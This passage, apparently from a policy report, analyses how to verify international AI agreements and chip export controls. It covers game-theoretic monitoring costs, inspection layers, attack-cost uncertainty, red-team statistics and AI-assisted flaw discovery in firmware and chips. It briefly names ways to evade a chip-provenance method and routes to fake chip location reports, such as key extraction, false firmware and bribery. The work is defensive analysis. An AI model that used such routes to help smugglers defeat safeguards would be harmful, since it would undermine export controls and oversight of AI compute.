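A chip leaves the same pattern in Shanghai as in Malaysia, so the pattern is not evidence of smuggling. All six models came out before the rental cap took effect on November 19. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwell chips abroad without a license. ChinaTalk estimates that renting gave them far more computing power than smuggling did, so renting is the more likely explanation unless other evidence points to smuggling. The pattern also identifies only the chip that created the starting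 values, so a developer could have used one Blackwell chip for that and thousands of older chips for the training.

Now that the method is public, a developer can easily defeat it by creating the starting values on an older chip or changing the software that generates them. It also works only on models whose weights are public. It may be most useful for directing investigations into models already released. The group estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, although it has little confidence in the exact numbers. Investigators could ask cloud companies whether they rented out that many chips at the time. If no contracts account for the chips, smuggling becomes a much more likely explanation.

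## What rival states would pay to monitor an AI agreement

Under export controls, a government checks chips that its own companies sold. Rival states that agreed to limit AI would have to check each other, and neither could fine the other for cheating, so the main penalty would be the end of the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when two such rivals would each pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating.

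In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop developing more capable AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development. Monitoring may reveal this in time for the other to resume too.

### The price of deterrence

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It secretly develops AI while the rival waits | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
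| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival develops AI | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, multiplied by the value of survival plus its share of strategic control, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control is worth 4 in total, split equally if both countries pause or both race to develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.

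Without monitoring, each country does better by developing AI whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, instead of the 2.5 each would get if both held back. With monitoring, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't notice in time, which is 0.7 more than it gets by complying, but only 1.0 if its rival does. Monitoring therefore deters cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

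Detection has to come within the response window, *w*, the months in which the rival can still recover its position by restarting. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month against a cheat, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Let *C*, *T* and *R* be the payoffs from cooperating, cheating undetected and racing. Deterrence then requires

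*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

Each country pays η*m* for the monitoring, and will join only if this leaves it better off than racing:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / η

An agreement can hold if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter both countries from cheating and both are willing to pay for it. Gan sets η at 27 and the window at 12 months when the pause begins. Deterrence then takes at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, and the countries are willing to pay for up to 0.056. An agreement still isn't certain, because both countries will race if each expects the other to cheat.

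### Why a longer pause needs more monitoring

Under the model's assumptions, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it closes the same gap faster. This leaves the leader less time to respond, and halving that time doubles the monitoring required.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left from cooperating |
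|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of monitoring equals the entire gain of 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for it.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. That limit comes from the schedule rather than the cost of monitoring. By then, too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible, because the countries need a window of 13.8 months and don't have one that long even on the first day.

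A treaty could keep verification workable for longer by also limiting the manufacture of new chips, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly option.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan offers these dates as an illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control. The price of monitoring is also an assumption. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one assumption at a time moves the end date a long way.

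| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also commit to equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's own response window shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

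In the row on the leader's own window, Gan assumes that a cheating leader needs to make as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of full-speed development. None of these versions lasts nearly as long as the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

A long agreement needs the danger of a race to be large enough to be worth avoiding but small enough that the leader's threat to race is believable. The model's payoffs assume a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the scenario behind the model puts the chance at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating until safety research has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28%, the countries gain so little from a pause that they would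 pay for monitoring for only the first few days.

Another assumption in the model is that even a temporary lead is valuable. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its lead before the leader gets there, for example to gain a military advantage.

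The 32% standard will probably look too low to a defense ministry, since about two in three violations would not be detected in time. A 90% chance of timely detection would take 0.19 findings a month at the start, about 3.5 times what the countries would pay for. They would agree to that level only if monitoring cost less than a third of Gan's figure. The model is useful for showing that monitoring must get cheaper or better as the response window shrinks, but its dates are too unreliable to put in a treaty.

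### New chips or added monitors

Gan's payoffs are not measured in dollars, so judging whether monitoring would be so expensive requires engineering estimates. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Flawed chips may need replacing |
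| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
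| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Any one layer, if complete, could verify an agreement by itself, and a cheater would have to defeat every layer in use. The last three layers need little new technology. They work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to report a violation.

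The first layer could be by far the most expensive. To illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips, Baker and colleagues multiply 4 million H100s by $30,000 to get $120 billion. At that price, replacing the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would cost about $600 billion.

Monitors added to existing data centers would be much cheaper. Cankaya, whose draft design relies on network taps, sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, expecting governments and companies to reject a more expensive system. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that taps on the cables entering and leaving a data center would cost under 0.01% of the data center's cost, and that taps on the optical cables inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%.

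The table applies all of these percentages to the same 4 million chips. But the estimates for taps are shares of the cost of a whole data center, so taps would cost somewhat more than the table shows.

| Option | Share of cost | Cost for 4 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every chip | 100% | $120 billion |
| Cankaya's upper limit for added monitors | 10% | $12 billion |
| Cankaya's preferred limit | 1% | $1.2 billion |
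| Taps inside the data center | 0.2–1.5% | $240 million to $1.8 billion |
| Taps at the data center's edge | Under 0.01% | Under $12 million |

Taps at the edge are cheap because much less data crosses the edge than moves between the chips inside. They could be enough alone if nobody could hide messages in the permitted traffic. Taps inside the building make hiding messages harder, but copper cables can't be tapped by splitting a beam of light. Cankaya expects that manufacturing of hardware to tap copper couldn't start for at least a year. Guards, inspections and the computers that analyze the records would add to all these costs.

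Inspectors also can't tap the network of a data center they don't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. It notes that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

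A cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. Once the declared data centers are well monitored, extra money is therefore probably better spent on intelligence and whistleblower rewards than on more taps.

### What nuclear inspections suggest about staff

Nuclear safeguards show how much work a permanent inspection system takes. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per location. If each activity cost $80,000, the high estimate for a BIS check, 3,000 of them would cost $240 million a year.

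An AI agreement might need far more inspector time at each site. The system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Keeping one inspector at each of the invented fleet's 500 sites every day would take 182,500 inspector-days a year, 13 times the IAEA's total. That would require about 830 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021. At $1,000 a day (an invented figure), it would cost $183 million a year, or 0.6% of the price of the chips. Finding and training the inspectors would probably be harder than paying them. Moving the chips into fewer, larger data centers would reduce the number of inspectors needed.

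These sums are small beside the losses that an agreement might prevent. Suppose cooperation is worth $1 trillion to each country. That figure is also invented, and it is much less than the $34 trillion that Jones's method gives for a 1% risk of death to all Americans. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57% of the gain from cooperation at the start, or $570 billion per country. Even replacing 4 million chips would cost about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many findings a month any of these systems would produce. Still, Gan's price of monitoring looks too high if it covers only money.

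### The cost in secrets

What inspectors learn may be a more serious problem than the money spent on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat that money as negligible compared with the costs of weapons and war. They argue that arms control usually fails because it is hard for monitoring to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons can also learn how best to attack it.

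In their model, one state can secretly build weapons while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving out discounting, a deal without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × prize − cost

The reward is the most that the other state could offer for compliance, the prize is the advantage of having the weapons, and the cost is that of trying to get them. Suppose the reward is 10, the prize is 60, the cost is 1 and λ is 10%. The deal then needs a detection chance of at least 44%. If satellites and spies provide only 30%, the states need inspections. But if the inspections expose military weaknesses, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the deal and exploiting them. If no level of inspection provides enough detection without exposing too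 much, the states cannot make a deal, however much they would save.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries were never convinced that the weapons programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad arms limits without inspections. The period's most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

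Gan's model leaves out the cost of exposing secrets. A simple way to include it is to add the value of the exposed secrets to η. No agreement can begin if η is above 47, so secrets worth three-quarters of the cost of monitoring would be enough to prevent one. The owner of a leading AI model could easily value its secrets more highly than that, because a thief who copied the model's weights would get the result of years of research.

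### Checking data without taking it away

Cankaya's design is meant to keep the secrets inside the data center. The taps turn all traffic into hashes, short digital fingerprints that don't reveal the data but would no longer match it if anyone changed it. The operator keeps the data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the data center. Those computers rerun the work and check it against the rules. Normally, they send out little more than confirmation that the sample passed.

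Neither state has to trust the other's chips, because each side supplies some of the checking computers and no data leaves until their results agree. Glass splitters in the outgoing cables give the operator a copy of everything the inspecting state receives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the taps. This approach avoids the need for electronics that both sides trust, which nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build and achieved only with extremely simple chips.

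A computer rigged to leak information could still send it out one bit at a time by causing errors, so the two states would have to agree on a maximum number of errors. Engineers still have to build some of the equipment, including a hard-wired device to remove hidden signals from network traffic, and test it against determined attackers.

If the design works, it would greatly reduce the fear that inspectors will steal AI models. It would do less to reduce Iraq's fear of what foreigners would learn from being there. The inspecting state would still know the location and rough size of the data centers, and would have sensors and perhaps guards on site. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that escorts have long accompanied nuclear inspectors. Governments may therefore accept this much exposure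 at commercial data centers.

Military data centers are harder to monitor because a government may refuse to let a rival's equipment into them at any price, but exempting them would give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it. The states could instead limit only what satellites can see, such as the number of very large data centers, much as the naval treaty limited large warships. That would protect more secrets, but satellites could not show whether the chips inside were serving customers or training a forbidden model. Vaynman argues in a later book, however, that during political upheavals such as a change of leadership, states that had expected a rival to deceive them sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

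## How unknown weaknesses change the estimates

The examples so far have mostly assumed that developing an attack on the hypothetical fleet's safeguards costs exactly $50 million. Nobody could know the exact cost for a real chip. At best, a government's experts might say that the cost is as likely to be above $50 million as below it, and that they are 90% sure it lies between $5 million and $500 million. A lognormal distribution describes this kind of uncertainty. The logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, so the cost is as likely to be below $5 million as above $500 million.

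### Why the average is misleading

The average of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by *e*^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. Here σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4, so the average cost is

$50 million × *e*^(1.4²/2) ≈ $133 million

The most expensive 5% of possibilities contribute about 40% of this average. The true cost has a 76% chance of being below the average and a 26% chance of being below $20 million.

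Relying on the average attack cost would make the fleet look much safer than it is. In the earlier example, smugglers keep $26 million from one site's 2,000 chips after per-chip costs. If the attack costs the average of $133 million to develop, they have to empty six sites to make a profit. But there is a 32% chance that it costs less than $26 million, in which case one site is enough. A government should therefore calculate the loss at each possible attack cost and average the losses, instead of averaging the costs first.

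### The attacker needs only one way in

Smugglers who want to fake a location report might extract the chip's key, install false firmware, exploit a mistake in the checking server's software or bribe an employee. Each route has its own cost, and they need only the cheapest. If each of *m* independent routes has a chance *F* of costing less than some amount, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *F*)ᵐ

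The table assumes that every route has the same cost distribution as before.

| Independent routes | Chance that the cheapest costs under $20 million | Median cost of the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | $50 million |
| 2 | 45% | $23 million |
| 5 | 77% | $10 million |
| 10 | 95% | $6 million |
| 20 | 99.7% | $4 million |

If there are five routes of attack, the median number of chips smugglers need to break even falls from 3,850 to about 800. Finding and closing the cheapest route would cut the chance of an attack costing under $20 million from 77% to 38%. The chance wouldn't fall further because the second-cheapest route often costs less than $20 million too.

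These figures somewhat exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because smugglers don't know in advance which route is cheapest. If they have to spend $3 million exploring each of the five, a $10 million attack costs $25 million in total. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes a real example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker who can use more than one of them gets a better return.

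Routes are rarely independent, because several may require the same skills or the same laboratory machine. If the logarithms of the five costs have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one is under $20 million falls from 77% to about 58%. If they are perfectly correlated, it falls to 26%, as if there were only one route. In that case, closing a single route achieves nothing, because the others cost the same. Making a step that all of them share harder, such as reading the key out of the silicon, is more effective. But a new technique that makes the shared step cheap would open every route at once.

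The number of routes is uncertain too. If one, five and 20 independent routes are equally likely, the chance of a cheap attack is the average of 26%, 77% and 99.7%, or about 68%. Putting the average number of routes, 8.7, into the formula would give 92%, which in this case overstates the danger.

A more common mistake is probably to count only the attack routes the designers have listed. If they list five and overlook three, the chance of a cheap attack is 91%, compared with 77% when only the listed routes are counted. The overlooked routes may also be the cheapest to exploit, since nobody has spent money on closing them.

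### What failed attacks prove

A chip maker can learn about its weaknesses by paying a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system in order to find them. Suppose each campaign has a chance *p* of success. If the campaigns are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If *p* were above the bound, a run of *n* failed campaigns would happen less than one time in 20. After 30 failed campaigns, the bound is still about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300, which would cost about $300 million at an invented price of $1 million per campaign.

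The bound applies to the chance that one more campaign of the same kind succeeds, not to the chance that the chip has a flaw. If 20 smuggling rings each made an independent attempt with a 9.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%.

The campaigns also have to resemble the attack the government fears. Thirty failures by ten-person teams working for three months show little about what the top state attacker described by RAND could do with 1,000 people and several years.

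Independence is just as hard to achieve. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs experiments on a closed processor and infers how its hidden parts work. On one commercial processor, the system made five attempts at each of 16 tasks, and 81% of the attempts were correct. It failed all five attempts at one task, which would have been extremely unlikely if every attempt had been independent with an 81% chance of success. Human testers who share the same training and tools are likely to miss the same things, so a maker should vary its red teams' methods. If 30 campaigns amount to only six different approaches, the upper bound rises from 10% to 39%.

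A test that finds no flaws becomes weaker evidence of security as testing methods improve. Anthropic tested nine of its models on 21 old software bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Each model received the faulty source code and had to find the bug without a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

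Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recognized most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. Sonnet 4.5 failed on all nine bugs that no model recognized, which puts an upper bound of 28% on its success rate. Mythos 5.2 succeeded on five of the nine (56%), and the third model succeeded on one. A red-team report from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to what the same budget can achieve now.

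Long review by human experts can lose its value in the same way. Experts had spent more than two years examining HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that an AI model then found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Systems in use today do not depend on HAWK. But AI chips sign their location reports, and a chip maker that built a signature scheme permanently into silicon would need to trust it for the chip's whole life.

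Many proposed safeguards have never been tested (*n* = 0). Baker and colleagues note that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for verifying an AI agreement, and they list red teaming among the work still to do. Without tests, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is 100%.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

When testers find flaws, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many remain. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish are in the next.

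Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a chip's firmware, another finds 15, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, there are

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The teams have found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 remain.

Anthropic's test contains some real data of this kind. Besides the 21 chosen bugs, the models found 316 others in old versions of the same projects. The maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore that years of ordinary work had found about 60% of the bugs that this kind of AI review can find. The figure is rough, partly because an AI model checked the findings and removed the duplicates.

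The method underestimates the total when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are ten easy flaws that both teams always find, and 40 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team finds about 14 flaws, and about 10.4 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 19, although there are 50. If the teams instead divide the work so that one examines the firmware and the other the circuits, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

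A maker can partly check for this problem by planting flaws of its own. If testers find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, which implies about 15 real flaws in total. Organizers of some hardware hacking competitions already give participants chip designs with planted flaws. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, report that different techniques exposed different kinds of flaws, so planted flaws need to be varied as well as realistic.

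Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers a slightly different question. It estimates the chance that the next discovery will be new:

chance of a new flaw ≈ flaws reported exactly once / total reports

Suppose a maker has received 100 reports describing 40 different flaws, 25 of them reported only once. About a quarter of future reports should describe a flaw the maker hasn't seen. If only two flaws had been reported once, the figure would be 2%, and the maker could reasonably conclude that this group of testers had little left to find. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the remaining flaws are, and a flaw that lets smugglers copy keys matters more than 20 that crash a chip.

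Both methods need records of duplicate reports, but makers usually treat duplicates as a nuisance. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, has called the duplicate AI-generated reports the project receives almost unmanageable.

Reward programs, a natural source of such data, have also been closing. Intel suspended a program that had brought in 105 of the 231 flaws it addressed in 2020 and gave no reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Researchers can still report flaws to Intel, but without pay. With fewer rewards, makers will also find it harder to use Schechter's method, which estimates the cost of an attack from the price of a flaw.

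### The tester who never reports

A hostile state can buy a few hundred chips, take them apart in its own laboratory and tell nobody what it finds. This undermines both estimates, because flaws that public testers have no chance of finding do not appear in their data. If public testers can find 50 flaws and another ten require equipment that only states have, more public testing will bring the estimate closer to 50 but never to 60.

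Repairs make the difference larger, because the maker fixes the flaws that public testers report, and a growing share of those that remain are ones only the state can find. If the public program reports few flaws in a year, its testers may only have run out of flaws they know how to find. The maker also can't count the state's failed attempts, because it has no record of chips destroyed in a foreign laboratory. A website's owner, by contrast, can usually find records of attacks on the server.

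A government can reduce this blind spot by giving some red teams the resources a state attacker would have, such as the design files, hundreds of chips and several years. Its own intelligence agencies may be the closest match to such an attacker, but an agency that wants to use a flaw against foreign chips has a reason not to report it.

### The surge in recorded flaws

In 2026, knowledge of software flaws changed faster than specialists expected. Publicly disclosed flaws receive a standard identifier called a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites two counts for 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU. CVE.ICU's count for all of 2025 was 48,150. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* reports that the US government's database had recorded 45,207 by late July, so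 more than half of the 2026 total appeared in under four months.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams had predicted about 59,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*). In June it raised the middle estimate to 66,000, but by mid-November the true count was almost 50% higher than that. The wide range was much more useful than the middle estimate, and the same is likely true for estimates of attack costs.

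VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with most of the surge in CVEs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes some of it to record-keepers adding old flaws to their catalogs and to the growing amount of software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounted for only 442 CVEs by November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total, so the ability to find flaws with AI is already widespread.

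Attackers have exploited only a small share of the flaws researchers have found. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* puts that share at about 1.4%, the same as before the surge in recorded flaws. For flaws found with AI, the share in the first half of the year was 1.3% (14 of 1,061), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that AI is so far helping defenders more than attackers.

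The share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady, but the number they exploit is still growing because the total number of flaws is rising rapidly. VulnCheck added nearly 500 exploited flaws to its catalog in the first half of the year, and the total had reached 1,363 by mid-November. Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

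The share of flaws known to have been exploited offers little reassurance about chip security. It counts only attacks that somebody noticed, and the owner of a diverted chip would be attacking its own property in private. Most criminals also have thousands of flaws to choose from and ignore nearly all of them, but smugglers who need to defeat one safeguard on one chip design will use whatever flaw works on it.

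Finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has. By May, Anthropic had used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of these, and more than 90% were real. The people who check reports and write fixes, many of them open-source maintainers, could not keep up.

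Large companies have coped better. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws that it fixed in one update of its Chrome browser. A chip maker as rich as Nvidia could presumably do the same for its firmware. But Google can update most people's browsers automatically, whereas a smuggler will not install a fix.

### From software to silicon

Much of a chip's protection is software, and AI has already found flaws in it. Anthropic's researchers used AI code review to find a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source "root of trust". A root of trust is the small part of a chip that checks whether other firmware is genuine. The flaw could have let Caliptra run unverified firmware, which would undermine any signed report that depended on Caliptra. The developers fixed the flaw before Anthropic published the result.

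In November 2026, Anthropic and Google disclosed that both had used AI to find a critical flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server makers base the firmware that starts a machine. Many companies therefore have to install the repair. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that the flaw dated from 2008 and had gone undetected through four revisions, security audits and automated testing. An attacker on the local network could use it to run code before the server's defenses started. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* adds that such code could bypass the checks meant to prove that the hardware is sound.

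Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the repair could take months to reach machines in use. Each manufacturer has to adapt it to its own products, as IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* explains. The two discoverers had planned to keep the details private until January 2027, but one firmware company published its repair early, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable*. Skilled attackers can work out the flaw from a published repair, so owners who have not yet received an update are now more exposed.

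Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently. If defenders and hostile states often find the same flaws, repairing a flaw will often remove one that a state could have exploited. One shared discovery is too little evidence to estimate how often this overlap occurs. Two AI companies are also more alike than a company and an intelligence agency, so they may be more likely to find the same flaws.

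The evidence for circuits is thinner. Chip designers write a circuit's logic as text, which AI models can read much as they read software. *SV-LLM* (2025) reported that large chip designs were too long for some models to take in, though this limit has probably become less important since. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells AI-assisted security tools, said its audit of Caliptra's more than 300,000 lines of circuit code had identified ten critical problems and over 50 high-priority ones. It gave details of only one type of problem, and a tool's warning does not show that an attack would work. Paria and colleagues use a simulation or a mathematical check to confirm possible flaws suggested by AI, which is a good standard for judging such claims.

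Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a design secret will protect it less than before. Without seeing the design, their agents identified features that matter for a known family of attacks, although this was on general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators. ENISA's scoring system gives an attack extra points if it needs inside knowledge, and those points will be too high if AI can obtain some of that knowledge from experiments.

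AI may help less with attacks that require cutting open a chip, because someone still has to operate the equipment and pay for the ruined samples. This probably affects the one-time cost, *K*, more than the cost per chip, *c*. Physical attacks can advance quickly too. In October 2025, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) reported an attack that defeated secure processors that use a newer type of memory, weeks after similar attacks had worked only on the older type. It added that several companies' marketing had overlooked such processors' known weakness to physical attacks.

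If AI halved the cost of every route in the earlier example, the chance that a single route costs under $20 million would rise from 26% to 44%. With five independent routes, the chance that at least one costs that little would rise from 77% to 94%. No study has measured how much AI has reduced the cost of attacking an AI chip, so the halving is only an illustration.

Even a slower pace of discovery could be more damaging for hardware than for software, because makers often cannot repair a finished chip's circuits. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a cheap attack on a chip's circuits. Over four years, the total chance is 19%. If the annual chance instead doubles each year, from 5% to 40%, the total is 59%. A government that assumed the first year's chance would stay the same would then greatly underestimate the risk to chips it could not repair.

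The maker can best fix weaknesses before production starts, when it can still change the circuits and outsiders usually cannot see them. It also knows what the chip is supposed to do, which makes AI review much more effective. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the source code alone, but 20 when the researchers told it which rule the program had to follow. AI should therefore help to secure new designs while making chips already in use less secure.

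Even new designs will have parts that the tools cover badly. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) finds that no dedicated AI security tools exist for systems that combine several chips in one package, as many AI accelerators do. Existing tools do not account for the connections between those chips, or for which manufacturers each part can safely rely on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists tamper-resistant hardware as an unsolved problem. A maker that used AI to remove every error from its circuit code could therefore still ship a chip that a laboratory can open and tamper with.

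## Setting a budget when the weaknesses are unknown

A defender who cannot list every weakness must choose between paying to protect everything now and waiting for an attack to show where protection is needed. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this choice in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. The attacker knows what each attack costs and uses the cheapest one still open, if it is profitable. The defender has only estimates, so an attack that looked expensive may turn out to be the cheapest. After each attack, the defender can block further attacks of that kind, and the attacker then moves on to the next cheapest.

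The example has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest is expected to cost about $15,000, and each of the others about $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack does $25,000 of damage. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, only the 11 cheapest attacks are worth considering, and a defender who knew all the costs would block exactly those. The table shows how many defenses to buy as the cost estimates get worse.

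| Uncertainty about attack costs | Best number of defenses, if the defender can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Best number at the start, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Low | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With low uncertainty, waiting lets more attacks through but raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%, because the defender spends less on routes that nobody would have used. With high uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once should buy nothing, since most of the money would go to the wrong places. If the defender can add more later, it is worth starting with seven defenses. A government that doesn't know where its chips are weakest therefore still has good reason to start spending, as long as it can adjust its defenses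 later.

Böhme and Moore give the real example of payment cards. When British banks began requiring PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. Chip smuggling has moved similarly. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had become four of the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, taking over demand previously met by direct shipments to China. The November 2026 export rule covers all four countries, so smuggling will probably move again.

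### When waiting costs too much

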